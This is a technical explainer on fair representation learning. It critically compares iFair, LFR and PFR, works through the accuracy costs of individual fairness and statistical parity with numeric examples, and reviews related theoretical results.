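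The effect on group fairness was mixed. Lahoti and colleagues report improvements of more than ten percentage points and say that all the datasets behaved similarly. With iFair-b, parity rose on every dataset, from 0.72 to 0.84 on COMPAS, from 0.81 to 0.85 on Census and from 0.81 to 0.98 on Credit. Equality of opportunity rose on COMPAS and Credit but fell from 0.90 to 0.78 on Census.

### Does iFair beat LFR?

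Lahoti and colleagues conclude that both versions of iFair achieve significantly better individual fairness than LFR, with equal or better utility. Their table supports this only on COMPAS, where iFair-b leads LFR by only 0.01 on both AUC and consistency.

The Census results contradict this. iFair-b's consistency is 0.01 higher than LFR's (0.93 against 0.92), but its AUC is 0.11 lower (0.65 against 0.76). iFair-a has the same consistency as LFR and an AUC of only 0.63. LFR is also the only representation in the table that clearly beats the lottery, which would have an AUC of about 0.72 at LFR's consistency.

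LFR and iFair-b have the same accuracy on Census, 0.78, and it may seem odd that their AUCs differ so much. If Lahoti and colleagues calculated AUC from yes-or-no predictions, it equals balanced accuracy, and the two scores together reveal what each classifier did. The thesis adds to the evidence that they did, since another chapter reports a baseline AUC of 0.898 on Census and 0.748 on COMPAS, far above the 0.77 and 0.65 in the iFair experiments. With 24 per cent high earners, solving for the share of each group that the classifiers identified correctly gives roughly the following:

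| Representation (Census) | High earners identified | Others identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 64% | 90% |
| LFR | 72% | 80% |
| iFair-b | 40% | 90% |

Logistic regression on iFair-b's representation missed six in ten high earners. On LFR's representation, it found more high earners than it did on the original data, but also mistook twice as many other people for high earners. Which representation is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which neither accuracy nor AUC measures.

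On Credit, the harmonic means are within 0.002 of each other, so the choice depends on whether AUC or consistency matters more. The original data score slightly better than LFR on both measures. The differences are also uncertain, because Lahoti and colleagues report results for a single split, and with a test set of about 330 people, an AUC calculated from yes-or-no predictions would have a standard error of around 0.03.

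Lahoti and colleagues also call iFair-b the overall winner because it is Pareto-optimal on all three datasets, apart from the extreme points. This is a weak criterion, since the original data also meet it wherever no other model has a higher AUC, and on Census iFair-b meets it only because of a 0.01 advantage in consistency.

LFR probably did much better than iFair-b on Census because it used labels to learn which information to keep. When tuned for AUC alone, LFR reached 0.77, as high as the original data, while iFair-b reached only 0.65. Both methods had the same choice of 10, 20 or 30 prototypes, so that number was enough to predict income. The fairness term was not the main obstacle either, because iFair-b's grid included μ = 0, which switches that term off. LFR also had labels on COMPAS, but its best AUC there was 0.59, against 0.65 for the original data. One possible reason is that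 the search stopped at a poor solution, since COMPAS has 431 columns.

*iFlipper* independently compares the accuracy of LFR and iFair on the Adult dataset at about the same consistency, using three kinds of classifier and two definitions of who is similar. LFR was more accurate than iFair in five of the six cases, by up to 2.3 percentage points, and equally accurate in the sixth. The gaps were largest with logistic regression, the classifier Lahoti and colleagues used.

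### Ranking people on Xing and homes on Airbnb

iFair's clearest advantage over LFR is that it can serve a task without yes-or-no labels. Lahoti and colleagues trained linear regression to predict scores for the candidates in 57 Xing job searches and the listings in 43 Airbnb searches, then ranked them by predicted score. The true score on Airbnb comes from ratings and prices. On Xing, Lahoti and colleagues defined it themselves, as a weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views.

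They measured the quality of a ranking in two ways. Kendall's tau is the share of candidate pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Average precision covers only the top ten. At each place held by a relevant candidate, one calculates the share of candidates up to and including that place who are relevant, then averages these shares. If the only two relevant candidates are 1st and 3rd, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The table gives means over all searches.

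| Data | Method | Average precision | Kendall's tau | Consistency | Protected group in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | Full data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.5% |
| Xing | SVD | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 31.8% |
| Xing | FA\*IR (p = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 38.2% |
| Xing | FA\*IR (p = 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 48.6% |
| Xing | iFair-b | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 31.1% |
| Airbnb | Full data | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 47.4% |
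| Airbnb | SVD | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 48.4% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR (p = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 48.6% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR (p = 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 51.2% |
| Airbnb | iFair-b | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 49.1% |

The comparison most favourable to iFair is with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress many columns into a few weighted sums, with no regard for fairness. On Xing, the two methods rank about equally well, but iFair's consistency is 0.19 higher. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) summarises the ranking experiments as showing that iFair has the best individual fairness but lower utility than the baselines. This is true of the comparison with the original data, but not of the comparison with SVD on Xing.

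Linear regression scores perfectly on the original Xing data because the true score is a weighted sum of columns in the record, which regression recovers exactly. This makes Xing a clean test of what the encoder discards. Three of the 59 columns determined the score, and without labels, nothing in iFair's training favoured them. A tau of 0.57 means that about one pair of candidates in five ended up in the wrong order.

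On Xing, the original data reproduce the true scores and have a consistency of 0.93, so candidates with similar records deserve somewhat different scores by Lahoti and colleagues' own definition. iFair's consistency of 1.00 means that it treated similar candidates as more alike than they deserved. Deleting gender left consistency unchanged, at 0.93 on Xing and 0.72 on Airbnb. Since deletion already satisfies iFair's definition of individual fairness, iFair's higher consistency must come from the compression.

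Even a consistency of 1.00 does not settle the complaint about ranks 5 and 30. Lahoti and colleagues note that consistency cannot be measured directly on rankings, so they compute it from the predicted scores. Candidates with almost identical scores still receive different ranks, which can be as far apart as first and fortieth. An early version of the paper shows iFair's top ten for "Brand Strategist". A woman with 226 months of work experience and 207 months of education rises from 28th to first place. Two men, one with 190 months of work experience and 88 of education and the other with 188 and 87, are 6th and 9th. The top ten includes three women, compared with five in Xing's.

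The Xing results also depend on how the true score is defined. Lahoti tried seven sets of weights and found no significant effect. But in the two cases where profile views had zero weight, average precision was 0.83 or 0.84, tau 0.69 or 0.74, and consistency 0.95 or 0.96. In the other five, average precision was 0.74 to 0.76, tau 0.55 to 0.58, and consistency always 1.00. A likely reason is that views vary widely, from 63 to 17,186 in the original top ten for "Brand Strategist". Averaging the prototypes tends to pull such extreme values towards the middle. The predicted scores then lie closer together, which raises consistency and makes the order harder to recover.

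### Predicting the protected attribute, and adding parity

Lahoti and colleagues also trained logistic regression to predict each person's protected group from the masked data (the data without the protected attribute), from LFR's representation and from iFair-b's. Predictions from iFair-b's representation were substantially less accurate than those from the masked data on all five datasets, so iFair removed some of the information about the group that the other features carry.

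The iFair paper gives this as the reason iFair also tends to help group fairness. Any classifier trained on a representation with no information about the group would satisfy statistical parity. It would not necessarily satisfy equality of opportunity, which compares only people with a positive label, because among them the representation may still differ between the groups. This would be consistent with the drop on Census.

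The test does not show whether iFair removes information about the protected attribute in particular. Reducing the data to ten to thirty prototypes discards a lot of information of all kinds, and iFair-b loses almost half its ability to predict income on Census. A comparison with SVD on the masked data, using the same number of dimensions, would have separated the effect of compression from that of the fairness term, but Lahoti and colleagues did not include one. Logistic regression can also miss information about the protected attribute that a random forest detects, as Louizos and colleagues showed for LFR.

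Where the law requires parity, Lahoti and colleagues recommend enforcing it after the representation is learned. They applied FA\*IR to rankings from iFair's representation. FA\*IR fills the ranking from the top, taking the best remaining candidate unless the ranking would then have too few members of the protected group. In that case, it takes the best remaining candidate from that group. The parameter p sets the group's target share. Since FA\*IR returns only an order, Lahoti and colleagues extended it to interpolate scores for the promoted candidates.

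They report that the combination can reach any required share of protected candidates. The loss in ranking quality depends on p and on the data. Zehlike and colleagues raised the share of young people at the top of a German Credit ranking from 15 to 30 per cent with little change in its quality. On Xing, FA\*IR without iFair lowered average precision from 1.00 to 0.93 with p = 0.5 and to 0.78 with p = 0.9.

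Adding FA\*IR removes one of iFair's advantages, because someone must now specify the protected group for each search and know which candidates belong to it. It can also reduce individual fairness. On Xing, FA\*IR with p = 0.9 lowered consistency from 0.93 to 0.85. iFair's scores are so close together that promoting a candidate may change them only slightly, but someone with the same record can still lose a place to that candidate.

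## Why fairness constraints cost accuracy, and when they do not

In most of the experiments with LFR and iFair, classifiers predicted less well from the representation than from the original records. One possible cause is the Lipschitz condition, which can rule out the most accurate decisions even when the decision-maker has everyone's complete record. The encoder may also erase information that a prediction needs. A third possible cause is statistical parity, which forces errors when the groups' base rates differ. This affects LFR but not iFair, which has no parity term.

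### The price of treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues' linear program gives the exact price of the Lipschitz condition for a decision-maker who knows how likely each person is to have a positive label. Let η_n be that probability. If both kinds of error cost the same, the program finds the acceptance probabilities ŷ_n that minimise

(1/N) Σ_n [ŷ_n (1 − η_n) + (1 − ŷ_n) η_n]

subject to |ŷ_n − ŷ_m| ≤ d(x_n, x_m) for every pair, with every ŷ_n between 0 and 1.

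The first term is the chance of accepting someone with a negative label, and the second is the chance of rejecting someone with a positive one. The objective and constraints are linear in the ŷ_n, so standard software can find the best solution. The program is large, however, because every pair of people adds a constraint, and the Census data contain about 1.2 billion pairs.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are of type A, of whom 90 per cent repay, and half are of type B, of whom 20 per cent repay. Without a fairness constraint, the bank accepts type A and rejects type B. It is right about 90 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second, or 85 per cent overall. If it accepts the two types with probabilities ŷ_A and ŷ_B, its accuracy is

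0.45 + 0.4 ŷ_A − 0.3 ŷ_B

If the metric puts the two types at distance 0.1, their acceptance probabilities may differ by at most 0.1. The bank gains more by accepting type A than it loses by accepting type B, so it accepts all of type A and 90 per cent of type B. Its accuracy falls to 58 per cent.

| Distance between the types | Type A accepted | Type B accepted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
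| 0 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 85% |

If the two types are a distance d apart, the best accuracy under the fairness constraint is 0.55 + 0.3d. Accuracy is lost because the metric does not match the labels. At d = 0.1, the two types are almost alike under the metric, although one repays more than four times as often as the other.

At distance 0.8, 24 of the 79 percentage points of accuracy depend on randomisation. A bank that gave every applicant a certain yes or no would have to treat both types the same, and could be at most 55 per cent accurate. Lecture slides from Duke University therefore call deterministic classifiers that satisfy the condition "useless". They add that the fairness holds only before the random draw. At distance 0.1, for example, every type A applicant gets a loan but one in ten type B applicants is rejected,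 although the two types are supposedly almost the same.

Dwork and colleagues also propose limiting the ratio between two people's chances instead of the difference. For two people at distance d, neither the chance of a yes nor the chance of a no may differ by more than a factor of e^d. This version allows distances above 1, but it is stricter than the difference version at the same distance. In the example, the best accuracy is 55 per cent at distance 0.1 and 63 per cent at distance 0.8.

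The measured loss also depends on the accuracy metric. At distance 0.1, the bank's acceptance probabilities are 1 and 0.9, which still rank type A above type B. The AUC calculated from these probabilities is 0.85, the same as without the constraint. It falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when calculated from the yes-or-no decisions that the bank draws. The Lipschitz condition thus restricts decisions much more than rankings, since the differences between scores can always be shrunk without changing their order. However, applying a cut-off of 0.95 to those scores undoes the constraint.

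All of this assumes that the bank knows the distance between every two applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a decision-maker who can ask for the distances of only a sample of pairs, and concludes that no method can then guarantee the condition for all pairs. Its version of the condition also lets the difference in treatment exceed the distance by a small amount τ. In the example, setting τ to 0.05 would recover 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

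### What an encoder can lose

An encoder f followed by a classifier h is itself a classifier on the original records, because h(f(x_n)) depends only on x_n. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, use this argument to show that the best classifier on a representation can't be more accurate than the best one on the original data. A representation can, however, leave the lowest achievable error unchanged.

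How much it rises depends on whom the encoder merges. People with the same representation get the same prediction, so a classifier does best by predicting the more common label among them. If an encoder merges types A and B from the example, 55 per cent of the merged group repay, and accuracy falls from 85 to 55 per cent. If it merges two equally common types with repayment rates of 90 and 60 per cent, accuracy stays at 75 per cent, because the bank would have accepted both types without the merge.

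Even that merger can hurt a different user. A lender that accepts only people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying would have taken the first type and refused the second. The representation combines them into a single group with a repayment rate of 75 per cent, so the lender refuses everyone. A producer who checks accuracy at only one cut-off, or for only one label, can miss such losses. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual evaluations because many of them test a representation only on the task that guided its training, which rewards methods for keeping just the features relevant to that task.

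The argument about the lowest achievable error assumes unlimited data. A real classifier learns from a finite sample, and a simpler representation can make it more accurate. Suppose three types of applicant each repay 70 per cent of the time, and a bank has three past records of each type. If the bank follows the majority of those records, it has a 22 per cent chance of rejecting a given type, and its expected accuracy is 61 per cent. An encoder that merges the three types gives the bank nine records on which to base a single decision. The chance of rejection falls to 10 per cent, and expected accuracy rises to 66 per cent. With many records, accuracy approaches 70 per cent whether or not the types are merged.

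McNamara and colleagues bound the loss from encoding data without knowing the task. If a decision rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the original records, applying it to the reconstructed record x̂_n instead of x_n changes the prediction by at most d(x_n, x̂_n). The average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities therefore rises by at most the average reconstruction error. A producer can guarantee this bound to a bank without seeing the bank's labels.

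Their guarantee for individual fairness uses the same step for both members of a pair. If no more than a share δ of people have a reconstruction error above ε, then for two people picked at random,

|ŷ_n − ŷ_m| ≤ d(x_n, x_m) + 2ε

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, at least 98 per cent of pairs would stay within 0.1 of the original limit.

This guarantee covers only a rule carried over from the original records, not a steeper one that a bank might train on the representation. The errors can also be so large that the guarantee rules nothing out. Two random Census records are about 14 units apart, and an encoder that captures half the variance has a typical error of about 7. Even if the metric counts 14 units as a distance of 1, ε is 0.5 and the allowance of 2ε is 1, which permits any two predictions.

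### How many errors parity requires

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under statistical parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates:

error in group 1 + error in group 0 ≥ |b_1 − b_0|

where b_1 and b_0 are the base rates. The proof takes two steps. Parity means that both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, q. In a group with base rate b, the average label and the average prediction differ by |b − q|, and the average error can't be smaller than the difference between the averages. The two errors therefore add up to at least |b_1 − q| + |b_0 − q|, and by the triangle inequality this is at least |b_1 − b_0|, whatever q is.

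On Census, 31 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women have a positive label, so if a classifier accepts both groups at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.19. For instance, a classifier that accepts 20 in every 100 people from each group must be wrong about at least 11 of the men and 8 of the women. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 0.095 or more. If the acceptance rates are only approximately equal, the minimum total error falls by the difference between them.

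The theorem covers every encoder and every classifier. It also covers predictions that are probabilities, because Zhao and Gordon define error as the average of |y_n − ŷ_n|, which is one minus yAcc, the accuracy measure in the LFR paper. But the bound explains little of LFR's loss on Adult. About two thirds of the people there are men, so the way to reach parity with the least error is to accept both groups at the men's rate and make all the errors on women. The resulting error is 0.19 × 1/3, or about 0.06. Parity alone would allow a yAcc of 0.94, but LFR scored 0.70.

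The results of Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult also stay well above the bound. They trained a neural network to predict income and an adversary to recover gender from the network's last hidden layer. A larger weight on the adversary's term increases the network's penalty when gender can be recovered. The last column below is calculated from the base rates in their version of the data, 0.310 and 0.113.

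| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Without the adversary, the errors already add up to 0.275, which is more than the 0.197 that exact parity would require. The bound rules out a perfect classifier with parity, but it does not show that this network had to become less accurate. Its overall error still rose by 0.9 percentage points as most of the parity gap closed. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

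The first steps towards parity reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because a classifier can begin by changing its decisions for the people closest to the cut-off. Accepting a person with a probability η of a positive label, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. This adds 0.1 expected errors for someone with a probability of 0.45, and 0.8 for someone with a probability of 0.10.

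The bound is specific to parity. Equality of opportunity, for example, permits a perfect classifier whatever the base rates, because a perfect classifier accepts everyone with a positive label in both groups. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lets the producer choose between the two kinds of target. One version of its training penalty makes the representation independent of the group, and the other makes it independent only among people with the same label. The method trains the encoder and a classifier together, because an encoder trained only on the penalty could satisfy it by mapping everyone to the same point.

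### The cost of mistrust

To calculate the cost of mistrust, McNamara and colleagues compare the best decisions from the cleaned data with the best a trusted party could make from the original records. They measure loss as the error in predicting the label, minus λ times the error in guessing a person's group from the decision. The second term lowers the loss for decisions that reveal little about the group.

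The trusted party's best rule is to accept a person when

η(x) − c_Y > λ (g(x) − c_S)

where g(x) is the probability of belonging to the group with the higher acceptance rate, and c_Y and c_S set the relative costs of the two kinds of error. With c_Y = c_S = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, someone who has a 60 per cent chance of repaying gets a loan if g is below 0.7. The rule asks for a better record from people who probably belong to the favoured group.

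The cost of mistrust is zero exactly when the trusted party would have made the same decision about everyone whom the encoder merges. Otherwise, it is at most

(l_Y + λ l_S) × average reconstruction error

where l_Y and l_S limit how fast the probabilities of the label and of the group change from one record to the next. In the worst case, the encoder mixes promising and unpromising applicants so thoroughly that the best decision is to reject them all.

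McNamara and colleagues trained a neural-network encoder on Adult and COMPAS, without using the labels, to rebuild the records while a second network tried to recover the group. As they increased the weight on hiding the group, group fairness improved, but the cost of mistrust and the share of people whose records were badly reconstructed both rose. The error in predicting the label rose only slightly, especially on Adult. They suggest that other features, unrelated to gender, were enough to predict income.

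That result is evidence against the idea that a producer without labels must lose a lot of accuracy. iFair also had no labels, and it lost almost half of its AUC above chance on Census. The scores and the encoders both differ. McNamara and colleagues' network passes 110 columns through 100 hidden units, whereas iFair reduces 101 columns to at most 30 prototypes. This suggests that compression hurt iFair more than the lack of labels alone did.

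McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) argue in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* that the benefit and the drawback of a fair representation have the same source. The representation restricts what a hostile user can do with the data, and it places the same restrictions on users who would have been fair anyway.

### What randomised representations change

Agarwal and Deshpande show that randomisation can remove part of the loss in accuracy. Their example has two groups of equal size. Everyone in the advantaged group has the same record, and three quarters of them have a positive label. In the disadvantaged group, half the people have that same record, and half of these have a positive label. The other half of the group have a weaker record and no positive labels.

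With no fairness constraint, the best accuracy is 75 per cent. A deterministic classifier that satisfies parity has to accept everyone or nobody, because it can't split the advantaged group, and either choice is right only half the time. A randomised classifier can accept half the advantaged group by lot, and everyone in the disadvantaged group who has the stronger record. Both groups then have a 50 per cent acceptance rate, and accuracy is 62.5 per cent.

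The same example shows how loose Zhao and Gordon's bound can be. The base rates are 75 and 25 per cent, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.5. Without parity they already add up to 0.5, with 0.25 in each group, so the bound gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy. Yet parity lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points even with the best lottery.

A producer can build the lottery into the representation. The producer sorts the people in each group by their probability of a positive label, cuts both lists at the same percentiles, and releases only each person's band. In the example, a random half of the advantaged group and the stronger half of the disadvantaged group receive code 1, and everyone else receives code 2. Both groups have the same share of each code, so any classifier that uses the codes satisfies parity. Accepting code 1 gives the same 62.5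 per cent as before. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that such a representation always exists, and that it loses no accuracy compared with the best randomised classifier that satisfies parity.

The construction can still be much less accurate than a classifier that has no fairness constraint. It also requires everyone's group and the true probabilities, but nobody has those probabilities in practice. Because it is designed for one label, it would sort people in the wrong order for a bank interested in another. Agarwal and Deshpande note that random decisions may also be inconsistent when the same person applies twice.

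### When the loss is zero

The Lipschitz condition does not reduce accuracy if it already permits the best decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, this means the metric must place everyone the bank should accept at the maximum distance from everyone it should reject. Smaller distances lower the best possible accuracy. Suppose two equally common types have repayment rates of 55 and 45 per cent, and the metric puts them 0.1 apart, which matches the difference between the rates. The best possible accuracy is 55 per cent without the condition and 50.5 per cent with it.

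If the bank wants good probabilities instead of decisions, the same metric does not make the predictions less accurate. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.45 satisfy the condition, and no other predictions have a lower expected squared error or log loss. So whether similarity agrees with the labels depends partly on what the user does with the predictions.

Encoding doesn't reduce accuracy when the discarded features add no information about the label to what the remaining features provide. iFair's synthetic test came close to this case, since it had only two ordinary features and the encoder could keep both. A producer who doesn't know the future tasks can't be sure this condition holds, because a feature that is useless for predicting income may be essential for predicting illness.

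In a third case, fairness lowers measured accuracy without making the decisions worse, because the recorded labels are biased. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, half of each group is qualified, and the applicants' records show exactly who is qualified. Past managers rated every qualified man as suitable, but only 40 per cent of the qualified women, chosen arbitrarily.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the recorded labels | Accuracy on true qualifications |
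|---|---|---|
| Accepts qualified men and no women | 90% | 75% |
| Accepts everyone who is qualified | 85% | 100% |

A model that maximises accuracy on the recorded labels rejects all women, because most qualified women have a negative label. The fair classifier is right about everyone, but it appears 5 percentage points less accurate when measured against those labels. Its measured errors are 0 for men and 0.30 for women, which sum to the gap between the recorded base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, so it meets Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly. All the measured errors that parity requires here are cases where the recorded label is wrong.

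McNamara and colleagues note that when past decisions are biased, a measure that ignores them, such as statistical parity, may be more suitable than one that compares error rates. But they advise against changing the labels, because a bank that cares only about its own records would have no incentive to predict altered labels. A bank that trains on cleaned records and biased labels will therefore still learn as much of the bias as the cleaned records allow.

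Base rates can differ between groups even when the labels are accurate. The Adult label records what people earned, and it can be accurate even if those earnings were the result of discrimination. The COMPAS label records arrests, which depend on policing. Telling accurate labels from biased ones requires outside evidence, such as later job performance, which an employer has only for the people it hired. People's judgements of who deserves equal treatment may also contradict the labels, and a method that follows those judgements will then score worse on accuracy by design.

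### Are fair predictions also the accurate ones?

Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, report a correlation that might seem to remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy. They trained Bayesian networks, which model how features depend on one another, on fourteen datasets, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. For each person, they tried every other possible value of the protected features and recorded the largest change in the predicted probability. They call this the fairness robustness level, although a higher level means the prediction is less robust.

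Predictions were less accurate for people whose results depended more on the protected features. On Adult, for example, accuracy clearly fell across ten equal groups of people ordered by this dependence.

On eight of the fourteen datasets, the level was zero for everyone in all ten rounds of cross-validation. In the trained networks, the protected features were irrelevant given the other features, so ignoring them did not reduce accuracy. These datasets included German Credit but not Adult. This is evidence that the protected attribute itself often adds little. The evidence is weaker for small datasets, such as one with 395 students, because training may miss a real dependence. It also does not cover proxies, which remain in the data. When Antonucci and colleagues forced the networks for these eight datasets to connect every feature to the label, the correlation appeared there too.

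The correlation between robustness and accuracy is measured across people under one model, so it doesn't show how accuracy for the same people changes when the model does. Confident predictions alone can produce this correlation. In a Bayesian network, changing a protected feature such as gender multiplies the odds of a positive label by some factor. If the factor is 2, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.67, but a probability of 0.98 rises only to 0.99. The second person's prediction is both more robust and more likely to be correct because the other features strongly predict the label. Forcing the model to ignore gender would change little for this person, but could still make predictions worse for everyone near 0.50.

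Antonucci and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. They suggest using an ordinary model for people whose predictions are robust and a fairness-constrained model, which may be less accurate, for everyone else. This could limit any loss of accuracy to fewer people. However, similar people could still be treated differently if they get different models, and predictions that are robust to a change of gender may still differ between two applicants with slightly different records.

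### Why parity and individual fairness conflict

Each kind of fairness has its own price, and imposing both can cost more than either alone. In Dwork and colleagues' loan example, 90 per cent of the protected group and 10 per cent of everyone else have low credit scores. Under individual fairness, everyone with a low score has the same chance p_low of seeing the better offer, and everyone with a high score has the same chance p_high. Parity then requires

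0.9 p_low + 0.1 p_high = 0.1 p_low + 0.9 p_high

which is true only if p_low = p_high. Individual fairness alone would have let the lender distinguish between good and bad credit, and so would parity alone. Together, they leave only rules that ignore credit scores.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a more general argument about methods that adjust a finished model's predictions. If the predictions differ between groups, the smallest adjustment that brings parity must depend on the group. Two people with the same features and the same original prediction can then get different results, which violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant. The exception is an adjustment that gives everyone the same prediction. Agarwal and Deshpande's lottery also has this problem, because a member of the disadvantaged group is certain of acceptance while a member of the advantaged group with the same record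 has a 50 per cent chance.

Dwork and colleagues point out a risk in giving up parity. A lender who wants to avoid the protected group could replace the worse offer with a hostile message that drives customers away. The treatment would be individually fair because everyone with a low score would see the message, but the lender would lose most of the protected group and keep most of its other customers.

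"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a compromise that keeps parity but enforces the Lipschitz condition only within each group, not between them. Each protected person receives the treatment of an unprotected person, drawn at random from a distribution that keeps the average distance between the two as small as possible. In the loan example, protected people with high scores are treated like unprotected people with high scores. Of the protected people with low scores, one ninth are treated like unprotected people with low scores and eight ninths like unprotected people with high scores. If the lender's rule for unprotected people is to show the better offer only to those with high scores, 90 per cent of each group sees it. However, a protected person with a low score has an 89 per cent chance of seeing the offer, while an unprotected person with the same score has none.

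Dwork and colleagues also consider changing the metric. If unequal access to education or credit has held back one group, its strongest members may be more like the strongest members of the other group than their records suggest. A metric that reflects this brings the groups closer together, and individual fairness then produces parity without a separate constraint. The remaining disagreement is about who is similar to whom, which data on past decisions cannot settle.

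## Similarity taken from human judgements

LFR and iFair measure similarity between people by a weighted distance between their recorded features. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, who had earlier developed iFair, criticise both methods for this in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019). Their alternative, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), starts from judgements about which people deserve equal treatment.

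### How feature distances carry past disadvantage

One example is the SAT, a standardised test for US students. Applicants can take it several times and report only their best score, but each attempt costs money, and African-American students score lower on average than white students. An expert might therefore consider an African-American applicant with 1,300 points as deserving as a white applicant with 1,350. A weighted distance can't express this judgement, because it can bring the two applicants closer together only by giving SAT scores less weight, which also brings together two white applicants with 1,300 and 1,350 points.

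Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, put the objection in general terms. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which contains the measurements. A college may want students with grit, for example, but have only a survey score for it. They define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space.

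If the observed distances differ from the true ones by at most ρ, and iFair changes the observed distances by at most ε, then the distances between representations are within ρ + ε of the true ones. Training can reduce only ε. If one group's scores understate its members' abilities, ρ is large, and an encoder with a small ε preserves the error.

Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that ρ is small "what you see is what you get", and show that nobody can guarantee fairness without it. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities whatever the measurements show. Since the construct space can't be observed, nobody can tell from the records alone which assumption is right.

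### Two ways of building the graph

Lahoti and colleagues argue that people can say whether two applicants are equally deserving, but not how far apart they are. PFR records these judgements as a graph that links pairs of people who should receive the same treatment. It needs judgements for only a sample of the training data.

If judges can compare everyone directly, they can either assess pairs or sort people into equivalence classes, for instance by rating each person from one to five. PFR then links everyone in the same class. Rating 1,500 people takes 1,500 judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes about 1.1 million. However, classes can separate people with similar ratings. If average ratings are rounded to whole numbers, 3.4 and 3.6 fall into different classes, even though 2.6 and 3.4 fall into the same one.

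If the groups are hard to compare without bias, judges rank each group separately. PFR then builds a graph that links people in the same quantile of different groups, with no links within a group. For example, researchers in machine learning collect more citations than researchers in programming languages, so a recruiter could rank each field separately, and PFR would link the top tenth of one to the top tenth of the other.

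Matching quantiles amounts to assuming "we're all equal". It also produces statistical parity if linked people always receive the same decision, for the same reason that Agarwal and Deshpande's percentile bands do.

### The objective and its solution by eigenvectors

PFR gives each person a representation z_n and minimises

(1 − γ) Σ_n Σ_m W^X_nm ‖z_n − z_m‖² + γ Σ_n Σ_m W^F_nm ‖z_n − z_m‖²

W^F_nm is 1 if the graph links persons n and m, and 0 otherwise. W^X_nm is exp(−‖x_n − x_m‖²/t) if either person is among the other's nearest neighbours in the original records, excluding the protected attribute, and 0 otherwise. The constant t sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. The first sum keeps neighbours in the records close together, the second does the same for linked people, and γ sets the balance between the two sums, neither of which uses labels.

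The map is linear, z_n = Vᵀx_n, so each coordinate of a representation is a weighted sum of the person's features. Suppose two protected students have test scores of 0 and 1, and two other students have 1 and 2. Judges link the weaker students of the two groups to each other, and likewise the stronger ones. Each record contains the score and a group code, 0 for protected students and 1 for the others. If t is very small, only the two students with a score of 1 count as neighbours. For a single coordinate, z = v_1 × score + v_2 × group, the objective is then proportional to

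(1 − γ) v_2² + 2γ (v_1 + v_2)²

With v_1² + v_2² fixed at 1, the best weights give these representations:

| Student | Score | z at γ = 0 | z at γ = 0.5 | z at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, weaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected, stronger | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Other, weaker | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Other, stronger | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Students with the same score have the same representation at γ = 0. At γ = 1, the map in effect subtracts one point from the unprotected group's scores, so linked students have the same representation.

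Without a constraint, PFR could set every weight to 0. Everyone would then be at the same point, and the objective would be 0. Lahoti and colleagues therefore require VᵀV = I, which means that the squared weights for each coordinate add up to 1 and that the weight vectors of different coordinates are perpendicular. The best weight vectors are then the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix

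X [(1 − γ) L^X + γ L^F] Xᵀ

Here X has one column per person, and each L is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of the corresponding W, minus W itself. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the loss from using that direction as a coordinate. Standard software finds the exact solution, so unlike those of LFR and iFair, PFR's result does not depend on the starting point. Encoding a new applicant's record requires only V, not judgements about that applicant.

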